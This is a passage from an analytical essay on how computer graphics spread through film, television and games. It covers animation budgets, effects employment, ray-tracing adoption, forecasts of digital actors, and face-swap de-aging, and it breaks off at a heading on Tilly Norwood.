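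The timing also fits poorly with Waterman's explanation. In 2025 dollars, the average budget of a hand-drawn feature rose from about $64 million in 1994 to $138 million in 1998, when only three computer-animated features had come out. Each average covers just four films, but a doubling is hard to dismiss. The competition that was raising animators' pay is a simpler explanation. Waterman attributes much of the rise in film budgets overall since 1975 to payments to stars and new income from video and pay television.

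The argument still explains why studios kept paying more for the supposedly cheaper method after animators' pay had cooled, which those other causes do not. It fits the *Toy Story* budgets well up to 2010. After that, computers kept improving and, as Blinn's law predicts, artists kept making their scenes more complicated, but the leading animated features did not get more expensive in real terms. Perhaps audiences had become harder to impress with more detail, as in the example where a third explosion adds nothing.

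### More artists, but not the same people

Film credits show a large increase in digital work. Follows's *How has the average Hollywood movie crew changed?* covers the 200 highest-earning films in America for each year from 1997 to 2016. The average crew grew from 350 to 620 people over that period. Visual effects grew more than any other department. The only department to shrink was special effects, which handles physical work such as wind, rain and explosions.

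A larger study, Follows's *Which film jobs are increasing and which are decreasing?*, covers 7,905 films released from 2000 to 2018. The average film credited four times as many visual effects workers at the end of that period as at the start. The biggest declines were in optical effects, the photographic adjustment of colour, and the handling of film negatives. Follows judges that most of the digital work was new and only some of it replaced physical processes. The growth in digital credits was therefore much larger than the loss of the older jobs, but an optical technician could benefit only by learning a different trade.

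Credits are an imperfect measure of employment. Someone who worked for one day counts as much as someone who worked for a year, and a person who worked on five films counts five times. Studios also limit how many names an effects company may submit, although Follows included people who had added their own uncredited work to the database.

Official statistics on employment in the United States are much less encouraging. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* (2001) and the editions of its *Occupational Employment and Wages* for 2002, May 2005, May 2008 and May 2011. The 2025 figures come from WageDex, a website that republishes the Bureau's data.

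| Year | Payroll jobs for animators and effects artists | Average pay in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 31,120 | $84,000 |
| 2002 | 34,150 | $91,000 |
| 2005 | 23,790 | $94,000 |
| 2008 | 31,500 | $93,000 |
| 2011 | 28,400 | $97,000 |
| 2025 | 19,970 | $113,000 |

Payroll jobs fell by 36% between 2000 and 2025, while average pay rose by about 35% after inflation. Sampling error is too small to explain the fall, but the Bureau has renamed the occupation, and changes in its job categories may have moved some workers into or out of the count.

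The figures also leave out the self-employed, who held 62% of the occupation's 57,100 jobs in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Special Effects Artists and Animators*. Total employment may therefore have grown even though payroll jobs declined. The Bureau expects employment in the occupation to grow by only 2% from 2024 to 2034, and notes that AI could reduce demand for routine work.

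Most of these people do not work in film. The film and video industries employed 5,640 of them in 2005, less than a quarter of the total, so the closure of Disney's hand-drawn department cannot account for most of the 10,000 jobs lost between 2002 and 2005. By 2024 the total had grown, and film and video made up 12% of it, or about 6,900 jobs. Film work in America thus grew slightly over two decades, while digital crews on the leading films became far larger.

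Outsourcing probably explains much of that difference. Film credits include artists anywhere in the world, while the Bureau counts only jobs in the United States. The careers publisher Vault reports that American job growth slowed as companies moved creative work to countries with lower pay. Outsourcing could also have raised average American pay, if companies moved the lower-paid jobs first.

None of these sources tracks individual workers. The Bureau's category includes people who make animation with film, video or computers, so an animator who switched from pencils to software would be counted in it both before and after. The total would also stay the same if a newly trained digital artist took an animator's job.

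Cox's rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of how many jobs were at risk. From 1998 to 2000, American studios released 4 computer-animated and 14 hand-drawn features, which by her figures would have needed 24,800 artist-years. From 2010 to 2012, they released 26 computer-animated features and 1 hand-drawn one, which would have needed 17,200. Employment would therefore have fallen by 31% even though the studios released 50% more films. The real fall was probably smaller, because a $200 million film such as *Toy Story 3* must have needed far more than the 600 artist-years the rule assumes. But studios did not have to offer the extra work to people who had drawn by hand.

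Physical effects survived better than some people expected. In VFX Voice's *High Demand Streaming Tight Schedules Mark Industry Growth*, the effects supervisor Neil Corbould recalls a colleague in digital effects telling him 25 years earlier that physical effects had five years left. He thinks the trade is "probably stronger now" than it has ever been. He has an interest in saying so, and the film credits show physical effects crews shrinking, but directors still hire them.

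### Why effects companies stayed poor

Effects companies remained insecure even as demand rose. Lucas said in 1993 that theirs was "not a high-profit business". Richard Edlund, the founder of Boss Film, told the Los Angeles Times that the film studios had closed their own effects departments when they found outside companies cheaper. The newspaper added that many people with powerful workstations were ready to undercut the large companies.

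By 1995 about 30 companies were competing for Hollywood's effects work, according to the Los Angeles Times. They had few customers. Steven Spielberg expected his films to provide about half of ILM's revenue that year, and ILM was by far the largest effects company. When computers got cheaper, more companies could bid for the same contracts, so most of the savings probably went to the film studios.

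Large films now split their effects work among many suppliers. *Infinity War* and *Endgame* each used 14 effects companies, by VFX Voice's count. This helps a producer finish on time, but it means no single company is hard to replace. Follows (2025) writes in *When was the Visual Effects business not in crisis?* that people regularly describe the industry as in almost permanent crisis, with bankruptcies, shortages of skilled staff and poor working conditions.

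Rhythm & Hues had hired staff from the companies that closed in 1987, and by the 2013 Academy Awards it was shutting down too. Bill Westenhofer, who worked there, accepted the visual effects award for *Life of Pi* at the ceremony. VFX Voice's *VFX Screen Credits* reports that 500 effects artists were protesting outside and that the organisers cut off his microphone before he could tell the audience about the closure.

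## Computer graphics in television and games

Film studios were the most demanding customers for CGI. Television producers needed smaller pictures and paid less for them, while games had to produce a new picture many times a second on a machine that a family could afford. Comparing the three helps to isolate causes of delay other than the price of computing.

### Logos and advertisements

Television companies were buying computer-animated logos and advertisements by the late 1970s. PDI, the company that later made *Antz*, opened in 1980 and relied largely on such work for years. McVey attributes television's early start to its more forgiving visual standards. That must be part of the reason, but logos also made financial sense. At the top price of $4,000 a second, a five-second logo cost $20,000. A network that showed it ten times a day for a year paid about $5.50 per showing. Logos also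 contained no people, and nobody minded if metal letters looked shiny and artificial.

Drama producers had none of these advantages, since most effects shots appear only once and have to fit in with footage of real actors. Producers therefore had to wait for much cheaper equipment.

### *Babylon 5* and its 24 home computers

The pilot of the science-fiction series *Babylon 5* was broadcast in February 1993, four months before *Jurassic Park* opened. Its spaceships were all computer-generated. *The making of Babylon 5* (Sears and English, 1994) describes a visit to Foundation Imaging, the small company that made them. The company had 24 Amiga 2000s, home computers made by Commodore, and used 16 of them only for rendering. Each of those 16 had 32 megabytes of memory and a Video Toaster, a video card that sold for roughly $2,000 and came with a 3D program called LightWave. The whole collection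 cost less than one Reality Engine, Silicon Graphics' six-figure high-end graphics system.

An average episode needed 6,000 frames of CGI, and each frame took 45 minutes to render on one machine. American television ran at 30 frames a second, so this was 200 seconds of footage, or perhaps 50 shots of four seconds each. The 16 machines took about 12 days to render an episode and under nine months to render a season of 22.

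This was possible only because television pictures were small. Modeemi's *How Babylon 5 Is Transferred to DVD* gives the size of the effects as about 720 by 480 pixels. Lucas estimated that film resolution was seven times higher. If rendering time rose in proportion, each episode would have taken about 82 days to render at film resolution, and each season about five years.

The budget was also small, at roughly $800,000 an episode, half that of *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, according to a fan guide hosted by Lysator, a Swedish student computer society. At the $3,000 a second that Digital Productions' work had cost in 1984, the CGI alone would have cost $600,000 an episode. Engadget (2018) concluded that CGI was the only way to make the show on its budget, but this was true only of CGI at desktop prices.

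Foundation Imaging used computer graphics for things that model-makers could not easily do. One fleet had hundreds of ships flying in different directions, whereas *Star Trek: The Next Generation* never showed more than 12, all of them static models. The ships had an unnatural sheen, but Ron Thornton, who ran the effects, said that he wanted "to make a cool shot" and didn't mind if it looked like CGI. People had less confidence in computer-generated creatures. When Thornton proposed a monster that eats brains, the director doubted that the effects could cope with much movement, so he kept the actors fairly still, which made them look a bit silly beside the thrashing monster.

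Cheap equipment also made Foundation Imaging less fragile than Digital Productions had been with its Cray. After Commodore collapsed in 1994, the company kept using its Amigas while it considered other machines. It later moved to 12 Pentium PCs and five DEC Alpha workstations. Engadget says these PCs and workstations were used for all of the first three seasons, but Sears and English found the Amigas still in use during the first, so the change must have come later than Engadget says.

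The low standard caused problems only years later. The crew had shot the actors on film, which could be scanned again for widescreen and high-definition sets, but the effects existed only at the resolution of a 1990s television.

### *ReBoot* and the limits of a lower standard

*ReBoot*, a Canadian children's series, is usually credited as the first half-hour series animated entirely by computer. It began in September 1994, 14 months before Pixar's *Toy Story*. The 13 episodes of its first season contained more than three times as much animation as the film. The story took place inside a computer, a setting that justified the plain surfaces and blocky cities.

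Fourteen months is a surprisingly short lead. If television needs one-seventh as many pixels, Smith's rule would put it 5 × log₁₀(7) = 4.2 years ahead of film. But that assumes equal money. Suppose a television producer needs q times less computing for each minute than a film producer and has b times less to spend on it. The lead is then

lead = 5 × log₁₀(q/b) years

*Toy Story* cost about $380,000 a minute and *Babylon 5* about $18,000, a 21-fold difference (b = 21). With q at 7, computer graphics would reach television 2.4 years later than film. To use them first, television producers had to accept much simpler scenes as well as smaller pictures. The calculation is crude, since neither production spent a fixed share of its budget on computing, but it explains why a lower standard alone did not put television far ahead.

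By the late 1990s the *Star Trek* series had also replaced most of their model ships with digital ones. CGI was probably routine in effects-heavy television by about 2000, a few years after film.

### The LED stages of *The Mandalorian*

Television's standards later rose to those of film. *The Mandalorian*, a *Star Wars* series that began on Disney+ in November 2019, reportedly cost at least $10 million an episode. ILM built the series a stage enclosed by a curved wall of LED screens about 20 feet high, and said that the production shot more than half of the first season there.

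The wall shows a digital landscape that computers render in real time with Unreal Engine, a program developed for games. Sensors track the camera, and when it moves, the computers redraw the part of the landscape in its view so that near and distant objects shift by the right amounts. The screens also light the actors and are reflected in the hero's polished armour. Artists find such reflections laborious to fake when they add the background later.

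The pictures were cruder than offline renders, but they didn't have to look as good because the wall was usually behind the actors and slightly out of focus. An alien setting had similarly lowered the standard for *Babylon 5*. The main drawback was that artists had to finish the landscape before filming, and a director who changed his mind afterwards lost much of the benefit. The method was therefore easier to adopt on a series that returned to the same places than on a film whose director liked to make decisions in the edit.

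### From drawn sprites to 3D games

Most games around 1990 used sprites, flat pictures that the machine moves across a background. Artists had to draw every pose from each direction, so a character with 20 poses that could be seen from eight directions needed 160 drawings. A 3D model can be built once and viewed from anywhere. *Doom* (1993) combined the two methods, placing flat drawings of monsters among walls that looked three-dimensional.

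3D games had existed since at least 1980, when the arcade game *Battlezone* showed tanks as glowing outlines. The difficulty was speed. A game running at 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds to draw each frame, about 1/80,000 of the time Foundation Imaging's Amigas took. Sega's *Virtua Racing* (1992) drew solid surfaces at that speed, but on expensive arcade hardware.

Consoles quickly brought down the price of computer graphics. Sony launched the PlayStation in Japan in December 1994 and in America the next year for $299. The Nintendo 64 followed in 1996 and cost $199 in America. Silicon Graphics designed its graphics chip, only two years after Foundation Imaging had ruled out the company's workstations as too expensive. The Nintendo 64 was cheaper partly because it was far less powerful than a Reality Engine, but sales volume also made a huge difference. If a chip costs $100 million to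 design, that comes to $100,000 per machine when spread over 1,000 workstations, but only $3.33 when spread over 30 million consoles.

Consoles also solved a coordination problem, because every PlayStation owner had the same 3D hardware and developers could build games around it without losing customers. Players paid for the machine, so developers avoided an expense like the Cray. By about 1998 most big console releases were in 3D, though this is an estimate because there seems to be no count like the one for animated features.

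PCs changed less uniformly because their owners bought graphics cards separately. In PC Gamer's *'GeForce 3 was such a transition for us'*, Nvidia's Huang calls his company's Riva 128 (1997) the first successful mainstream graphics accelerator, although the rival Voodoo card had sold well to players a year earlier. Developers could not assume that a customer had a graphics accelerator. The games that PC Gamer recalls from 2001, when the GeForce 3 cost $500, include *Civilization III* and *Baldur's Gate II*, which both still drew their worlds with flat pictures. Handheld consoles are better evidence that hardware determined when games moved to 3D. Nintendo's Game Boy Advance (2001) had no 3D hardware, and sprites remained normal on it for years after they had become unusual on the company's home consoles.

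The first 3D games looked worse than 2D games in some ways. Their characters were made of a few hundred flat polygons, whereas sprite artists had controlled every pixel. Frame rates also fell, from 60 frames per second in *Super Mario World* (1990) to 20 in *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* (1998).

PlayStation surfaces also bent and swam as the player moved, because the machine took a shortcut with texture mapping. Consider a floor tile whose near edge is at distance z₀ and whose far edge is at z₁. The point that belongs halfway between the two edges on the screen lies this far along the tile:

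(1/z₁) / (1/z₀ + 1/z₁)

When a floor's far edge is three times as distant as its near edge, the point halfway between them on screen should show the part of the floor's pattern a quarter of the way from the near edge. The PlayStation did not divide by distance, so it drew the middle of the pattern there, which put the pattern out of place. Developers hid the error by cutting floors into smaller tiles, which took extra processing time.

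The loss of visual variety lasted longer. Early graphics chips had built-in lighting and shading methods, and Huang recalls that computer graphics had come to look "exactly the same". The GeForce 3 let developers write their own shaders, as film artists had done since the 1980s. Players still bought 3D games in enormous numbers while all these faults were most visible. They evidently valued being able to walk around inside a world more than a clean picture.

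### Ray tracing: the long wait and the first cards

For a long time, people expected ray tracing to be the next big change in games. Around 1980 Turner Whitted, one of the technique's pioneers, joked that doing it in real time would take a Cray computer for every pixel.

The joke can be turned into a forecast. A picture of 500 by 500 pixels would need 250,000 Crays, a gap that would close in 27 years under Smith's rule. Getting from an $8 million Cray to an $800 graphics card would take another 20 years, which puts the date at about 2027. Optimists expected it much sooner. In 2008 Intel showed a ray-traced version of a commercial game running on a 16-core machine, but the following year it cancelled the consumer graphics chip it had been developing. A 2013 SIGGRAPH course was titled "Ray Tracing is the Future and Ever Will Be".

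Nvidia's first consumer cards with ray-tracing circuits went on sale on 20 September 2018. Tyson (2026), in *The PC gaming ray tracing obsession began with the first RTX 20*, notes that few games could use them. The cards arrived nearly a decade earlier than Whitted's joke had forecast, partly because they did less work than he had in mind. Games traced a few rays for selected effects, such as reflections, drew everything else in the old way, and used software to clean up the noise.

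### Owning the hardware and using it

In April 2021, TechRadar's *Nvidia is struggling to get people onto GeForce RTX GPUs* (2021) reported that 85% of Nvidia GeForce owners still had no card with ray-tracing hardware. Ownership then rose quickly. In *State of GPU Hardware (End of Year 2025)*, Bulatov (2025) sorted the cards in the November 2025 hardware survey by Steam, the largest PC games shop. His figures add up to 65% of users with ray-tracing hardware, 23% without it and 12% unknown. Club386's separate count a month earlier, *Over a fifth of PC gamers use GPUs with no ray tracing* (2025), found a similar share without it, at least 21%.

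Bulatov's shares imply that 80% of Nvidia owners had a ray-tracing card. A logistic curve through 15% in April 2021 and 80% in November 2025 has k = 0.68, a midpoint in late 2023 and a 10-to-90 time of 6.4 years. The two surveys covered different people, so the figures are rough, but ownership clearly spread faster than computer animation did among American feature films. By November 2026 the two most common cards on Steam were ray-tracing models, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026), which covers only users who agree to take part.

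Many people got the hardware simply by replacing an old card, so ownership overstates use. Nvidia's own data, reported by Caulfield, in *The New Standard in Gaming*, show how many people turned ray tracing on:

| Card generation | Year of data | Share turning ray tracing on |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 20 | 2018 | 37% |
| RTX 20 | 2023 | 43% |
| RTX 30 | 2023 | 56% |
| RTX 40 | 2023 | 83% |

Tech4Gamers' *Nvidia Claims Over 90% Gamers With RTX 50xx Series Cards* gives a figure of 90% for the RTX 50 cards, released in 2025, but it is not entirely clear from the wording whether this refers to ray tracing or to Nvidia's features in general.

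If those rates still held in November 2025, about 41% of Steam users turned ray tracing on with an Nvidia card, compared with 58% who owned a suitable one. The 41% is probably too high. The rates in the table cover only people who played games that supported Nvidia's features, and someone who tried ray tracing briefly may count the same as someone who always used it. Most playing time also goes to older games, with games released in 2025 taking up only 14% of that year's playing time on Steam, according to Outlook Respawn (2025).

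Console players seem less keen on ray tracing. Many games let them choose between a fidelity mode, which may add ray tracing but runs at 30 frames a second, and a performance mode, which usually runs at 60. Push Square's *PS5 Performance Mode* (2024) quotes Mark Cerny of Sony as saying that players choose performance about three-quarters of the time. This suggests that most players prefer smooth movement to better lighting when they have to choose, though it is only an indirect measure of interest in ray tracing, since some performance modes include it and some fidelity modes don't.

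The share of new games that use ray tracing is much lower than either ownership or use. NVIDIA's *RTX. It's On* counts over 800 games and applications that use RTX, a label that also covers titles with only AI-assisted rendering. PC Gamer's *More than 19,000 games launched on Steam this year* (2025) reports 19,112 releases that year. Even if all 800 had come out in 2025, they would have made up only about 4% of the total. Almost half of those releases had fewer than ten reviews, and leaving them out raises the maximum to about 8%. Ray tracing is much more common in big-budget games, so whether it has reached majority use depends on which games count as comparable.

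### When developers stop offering a choice

Optional ray tracing gives a developer extra work, because the game still needs a second lighting method for players who don't use it. Ray tracing saves work only when the developer drops the old method, which loses customers who lack the hardware. Bulatov judged at the end of 2025 that requiring newer graphics features was becoming reasonable. Club386 names *Indiana Jones and the Great Circle* as one of several games that already required ray tracing. Bulatov also expected AI companies' heavy buying of memory to make graphics cards more expensive, which would slow the replacement of old cards.

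*Grand Theft Auto 6*, the biggest game of 2026, doesn't let console players choose a performance mode without ray tracing. Judd (2026), in *The Big GTA 6 Console Comparison*, found ray-traced lighting and reflections on all four consoles that run it, with a target of 30 frames a second. The cheapest, the Xbox Series S, renders at only 720p, a quarter as many pixels as the standard PlayStation 5, and still often misses the target. Linneman (2026), in *Grand Theft Auto 6*, considers the low frame rate a deliberate but contentious trade for a more detailed simulation. Millions of people who would have picked a performance mode are now using ray tracing. Use can jump like this in a single month, which a curve fitted to players' earlier choices would not have predicted.

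### Comparing the lags

The table compares the main changes. "Breakthrough" means the production or machine after which others followed quickly. The dates for routine use in film, television and games are estimates.

| Change | First paid use | Breakthrough | Majority or routine use | Years from first paid use | Years from breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGI in live-action film | 1976 | 1993, *Jurassic Park* | about 1997 | 21 | 4 |
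| Computer-animated features | 1985, scenes in *The Black Cauldron* | 1995, *Toy Story* | about 2002 | 17 | 7 |
| CGI in television | late 1970s | 1993, *Babylon 5* | about 2000 | about 22 | 7 |
| 3D games | 1980 | 1994, PlayStation | about 1998 | 18 | 4 |
| Ray tracing in games | 2018 | 2020, new consoles | not reached across all new games | over 8 | over 6 |

The first four changes took similar lengths of time from first paid use, despite their very different customers. Each began when somebody could sell a crude version and finished after good hardware became cheap in the 1990s. Within that period, computer graphics were used earlier where the required standard was lower. *Babylon 5* was broadcasting more than three minutes of CGI a week when *Jurassic Park*, with a far larger budget, had about six minutes of computer-generated dinosaurs in total. But the breakthroughs are easy to identify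 only in hindsight, and in 1985 an analyst could reasonably have chosen *The Last Starfighter* as the breakthrough.

Games made the final step quickly because a console generation gave thousands of developers the same new hardware at once, whereas film studios bought their own equipment and could each wait for a rival to take the risk. Yet the consoles of 2020 all had ray-tracing hardware, and most players still chose a higher frame rate when they could. In the 1990s, players had accepted lower frame rates in exchange for 3D worlds that sprites could not provide. Ray tracing also lowers frame rates, but it mostly improves the lighting of worlds that players can already explore.

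## Predictions that computer-made actors would replace people

Digital people became convincing well after spaceships, dinosaurs and game worlds did, but forecasts of computer-made actors began early. In December 1991, a few months after *Terminator 2* opened, the magazine *Compute!* (1991) announced that "the age of synthetic stars is upon us".

Gordon Bell, chief scientist at Stardent Computer, was more cautious the following month. According to the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, an article in The Futurist reported his view that gigabit chips could be in use by 2002. He thought chips that powerful would let film-makers replace traditional techniques with realistic computer-generated scenes, and that computers would generate real actors and place them in real scenes. Bell gave a date for the chips but not for the actors, so his prediction about actors can't be checked against a deadline.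 If he meant digital copies of existing people, he described later practice fairly well.

For most of the 1990s, digital people stayed in the background. The Christian Science Monitor's *A star is ... generated* reported in 1999 that directors were using "synthespians" to save on extras in crowd scenes, where viewers could not see their faces closely.

### The cast of *Final Fantasy*

Square, a Japanese games company, made the first feature film with an entire cast of realistic computer-made humans, *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within* (2001). Lemley reported in *Virtual You* that 200 people from 22 countries spent four years making the characters. Time's *A Painstaking Fantasy* had mentioned a rumoured budget of $70 million, Lemley put it at $115 million just before the release, and The Numbers' *Final Fantasy* puts it at $137 million.

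Performers wore about 35 reflective markers while 16 cameras recorded their movements. Robertson (2001), in *Reality Check*, reports that Square planned to capture about a quarter of the body movement this way but ended up capturing 90%. Motion capture was most useful when characters were standing still, because animators found it hard to invent the small shifts of weight that people make. Animators still animated the faces by hand, using several hundred controls for the heroine, Aki Ross. Her hair took a fifth of all the rendering time.

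The boldest claims came from outside the production. Hollywood.com's *Behind "Final Fantasy"* promised computer-made people who looked as real as Tom Cruise or Julia Roberts. Hoyt Yeatman, an effects supervisor at Disney, told Lemley that within a year a digital person could appear on screen beside a real one and nobody would be able to tell them apart. Tom Hanks was "very troubled" by the prospect and thought it would happen, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Digital actors could replace Hollywood stars', says Hanks*.

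Square's own staff were more cautious. They called the style "hyperreal", and the producer Jun Aida told The Irish Times, in *Virtual actors on big screen not just a fantasy*, that photo-real people were possible in still pictures but not in animation. Aida had an obvious reason to lower expectations, but he was right. The animation director, Andy Jones, admitted to Robertson that the characters' appearance was better than their movement, especially in their faces.

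The film earned $85 million, and SlashFilm's *The Video Game Movie Flop That Caused Its Studio To Shut Down* reports that Square Pictures closed after the losses. The director had hoped to cast Aki in other films, perhaps as a hard-boiled detective, according to the Associated Press' *'Final Fantasy' Changes Performer Role* (2001). Expensive hand-drawn science-fiction films were failing in the same years, so the failure doesn't prove that audiences rejected digital people. But using digital actors didn't save money, because they cost more than most real casts and the studio still hired stars such as Alec Baldwin for the voices.

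### Alvy Ray Smith's forecast

Smith made his first forecast in November 2000, in Scientific American, under the title *Digital Humans Wait in the Wings*. He tightened it two years later. Smith (2002), in *The Reality of Simulated Actors*, separated acting from the appearance of actors and made a prediction about each:

1. Computers will not replace acting "in any known way in any known timeframe".
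2. Within 20 years, film-makers will be able to replace the appearance of a lead actor throughout a feature film.

He attached unusually clear conditions to the second prediction. The digital lead must have as much screen time and dialogue, and as many close-ups and medium shots, as an ordinary lead. At least one accomplished human actor who belongs to the Screen Actors Guild must drive the character, including its voice.

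Smith thought this would take 10,000 times more computing power within a typical film budget, the increase his rule predicts over 20 years. But he seems to have chosen the 20 years first. In an excerpt from his later book, published as *Why neural networks won't replace actors*, Smith says he reused the time it had taken to get from the idea of a computer-animated film to *Toy Story* (1995). The 10,000-fold figure therefore adds little independent support for the 20-year estimate.

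His other technical figure implies a much shorter wait. Smith and his colleagues had long believed that a still picture would look real at about 80 million polygons per frame. In a 2002 talk, summarised in Joho the Blog's *Alvy Ray Smith on Digital Actors*, he put *Toy Story* at five to six million and *Toy Story 2* at twice that. Going from 11 million to 80 million is a 7.3-fold increase, which takes

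5 × log₁₀(7.3) = 4.3 years

at Smith's rate. Counting from *Toy Story 2* in 1999, the threshold would have arrived in about 2004. Smith himself allowed another five to ten years from 2002.

Smith expected movement to be the harder part. He counted about 100 controls in Woody's face, roughly half the number that Pixar's staff had published, and 1,000 in the face of Al, the toy collector in *Toy Story 2*. He thought a convincing human might need tens of thousands, too many for any animator to handle directly. He called this the control problem, and his estimates varied widely. A month before he finished the paper, he had told UPI that a human face would need hundreds of thousands or even millions of controls, and that hiring actors might be cheaper.

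### From stunt doubles to younger stars

Smith also predicted, correctly, that digital people would first appear in cameos of increasing length. *Spider-Man 2* (2004) used digital versions of Tobey Maguire and Alfred Molina for stunts that no real camera could have followed. MIT Technology Review's *The New Face of Hollywood* (2005) describes how each actor spent a day in a "light stage", where cameras photographed his face while lamps flashed from every direction.

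The method works because light adds up. If P₁ is a photograph of the face lit only by the first lamp, P₂ by the second and so on, then the same face on a film set looks like

w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + …

where each w is the brightness of the light that reaches the set from that lamp's direction. The artists could therefore match any scene without working out how skin scatters light. Movement was still difficult, and animators posed the faces frame by frame.

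*The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* (2008) depended on a digital face for much longer, with the aged Brad Pitt on screen for much of the first hour. Digital Domain filmed Pitt performing on a soundstage and applied his expressions to a digital head, while a body double played the scene on set (Computer Graphics World, 2009). If computers kept to Smith's rule, they had improved only about 16-fold since 2002, far less than 10,000-fold, so computing power was probably not the main obstacle to a convincing head.

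Smith counts the film as a success for his forecast, and it partly is, but making a convincing 80-year-old Pitt was easier than it looks. A character designer on *Final Fantasy* told Lemley that old people are easier to make, because the detail in their skin distracts viewers from mistakes. Audiences also had no real 80-year-old Pitt to compare with the digital version.

For *Gemini Man* (2019), Weta Digital built a fully digital version of Will Smith at 23 to act opposite the real one, according to a Hollywood Reporter article quoted in PJ Media's *All-Digital Hollywood Actors?* (2019). In *The Irishman* (2019), ILM gave Robert De Niro and his co-stars younger faces but kept their bodies, so De Niro still moved like a man in his seventies. *Here* (2024) used AI to make Tom Hanks look young, 23 years after Hanks had worried about losing his job to a computer.

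| Character | Leading role? | What was digital | Realistic human? | Screen time, dialogue and close-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gollum, *The Two Towers* (2002) | No | Everything | No | Too little |
| Benjamin Button (2008) | Yes | Head | Yes | Too little, since Pitt's own face takes over |
| Junior, *Gemini Man* (2019) | Second lead | Everything | Nearly | Close to enough |
| Frank Sheeran, *The Irishman* (2019) | Yes | Face, in the younger scenes | Yes | Enough only if the older scenes count |
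| Richard, *Here* (2024) | Yes | Face, in the younger scenes | Yes | Few close-ups |

The forecast was most accurate in predicting that human actors would drive the characters, as they did in all of these cases. Even Gollum, whose face animators shaped by hand, followed Andy Serkis's performance. But no film clearly met all the conditions by 2022. *Gemini Man* came closest, and could count under a generous reading. *Here* came out two years after the deadline, and it would not have qualified anyway because Smith required complete replacement and the film kept Hanks's body.

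The published version of *The Reality of Simulated Actors* also contains a harder target, the first completely digital "live-action" film with fully realised human beings. Nobody has made one. Disney's 2019 remake of *The Lion King* was almost entirely digital and looked like live action, but it had no people. When the 20 years in his 2000 forecast ran out, Smith also concluded that film-makers could replace an actor's appearance, but that nobody had made an emotionally convincing film using only digital humans.

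Smith's conditions have a serious gap because they specify everything about the role except how real the person must look. If any human figure counts, *Final Fantasy* had already met the conditions before Smith wrote them down. If aliens count, *Avatar* met them in 2009, with a lead who spends much of the film in an alien body. The forecast has a deadline and four measurable conditions, but it can still be judged anywhere from "already true" to "not yet" because it sets no standard for realism, which is the hard part.

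The best forecast of the period was less dramatic than either of Smith's. At a Digital Domain panel in about 2000, a speaker quoted by SHOOTonline predicted that De Niro or another revered actor would play a digital character that looked nothing like him, and that the technique would become "another type of make-up". De Niro was instead made to look younger, but studios have used the technique much like make-up.

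### How much of the delay was the uncanny valley?

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like a robot more as it becomes more humanlike, but that when it is almost human, their liking drops sharply and turns into unease. It recovers once the likeness is nearly perfect. Mori called the drop the uncanny valley. Smith had the same idea in mind when he explained that Pixar avoided realistic people because the word for something almost but not quite human was "monster".

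The usual example is *The Polar Express* (2004), in which Tom Hanks played five characters through performance capture. The Independent's *Attack of the avatar* called the result "weirdly alienating". The film still earned well over $250 million worldwide, so unease did not keep most families away.

Another, simpler explanation is that people are very good at noticing mistakes in faces. In about 2004, researchers at the University of Southern California showed volunteers brief glimpses of real and digital faces. J. P. Lewis told MIT Technology Review that after a year's work they "couldn't fool people for a quarter of a second". The experiment tested whether people could spot digital faces, not whether they disliked them, so it doesn't show that an uncanny valley exists. If viewers only notice mistakes, each improvement a film studio makes helps a little, but if there is a valley, making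 a cartoon character more realistic may make viewers like it less.

Characters who aren't human offer a rough test of how much the difficulty of human likeness delayed digital actors, because viewers have no real example to compare them with. Studios need much the same rendering and performance capture for a talking alien as for a digital man. *Avatar* had a convincing alien lead in 2009, 14 years after *Toy Story*. The nearest human equivalent, *Gemini Man*, came ten years later. On this comparison, the special difficulty of human likeness explains at most about ten of the 24 years between *Toy Story* and *Gemini Man*. Studios spent the other 14 on problems that digital aliens and digital people share.

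Even ten years is probably too much, because film-makers had little reason to hurry. A director has to make an alien but can hire a human actor. Hot Air's *Will Smith, Robert De Niro, and the rise of the all-digital actor* (2019) quotes an interview in which Chris Nichols, a specialist in digital humans, still called them "extraordinarily expensive", with teams of people working for months. That expense made sense mainly when the story needed a star to appear at an age they couldn't play themselves.

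Audiences were also paying partly to see stars. Gallup found that 58% of Americans made a special effort to see films with particular actors. Kenneth Womack, an English professor interviewed by Penn State, said that digital actors would give fans nobody to gossip about. This helps to explain why studios spent so much on younger versions of Pitt, De Niro and Will Smith, and so little on new digital stars after Aki Ross. Computer Graphics World's *Just Pretty Faces?* (2004) argued that directors' resistance was out of proportion to what digital actors could do, but its argument relied on a man who created digital actors for a living.

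In *The Racist Legacy of Computer-Generated Humans*, Kim (2020) argues that film-makers had perfected skin and hair only for white people. *Gemini Man* is a partial counterexample, but one expensive character is little evidence of what the standard tools could do.

### A way round the control problem

Smith hoped to be surprised by methods that avoided building a model and moving it with controls, and he had seen several prototypes. Lemley's article describes one from 2001, the Voice Puppet, which Matthew Brand developed at Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratory. The program learned from a video of someone talking which facial movements went with which sounds. It could then animate that person's picture to match any recording. Brand saw the whole subject as mapping one thing to another and predicted that "learning will beat any artist in the long run".

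Mark Sagar, who led the work on digital faces for *Spider-Man 2*, expected the opposite. He told MIT Technology Review that mathematical models of movement and light would eventually replace the collection of large amounts of data. So far, Brand's prediction looks closer to the truth.

The AI used to change an actor's age shows why. Like a video model, a basic face-swapping system compresses pictures and then reconstructs them. It has one network for compressing, the encoder E, but two decoders. One decoder trains only on the young Hanks and the other only on the older Hanks. Training adjusts the networks until

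D_young(E(young picture)) ≈ young picture
D_old(E(old picture)) ≈ old picture

Both decoders use the same encoder, so it has to describe the two faces in the same terms, such as expression, gaze and lighting. To make Hanks younger, the system encodes a new picture of him and sends the result to the other decoder:

D_young(E(old picture))

When Hanks smiles, the young face smiles too, without anyone building a face or setting controls. This solves Smith's control problem because an actor already knows how to operate tens of thousands of facial "controls" without thinking about them. The approach needs plenty of footage of the younger face, which exists for a film star but not for an invented character.

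Text-to-video models produce a person without copying a performance. They solve what Smith called the model problem, making a convincing human figure, but they bring back the control problem in a different form. A director can type "she hesitates before answering", but can't easily ask for the same take with the hesitation half a second shorter. Generative AI therefore does what Smith hoped for best when an actor is still involved.

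### Tilly Norwood

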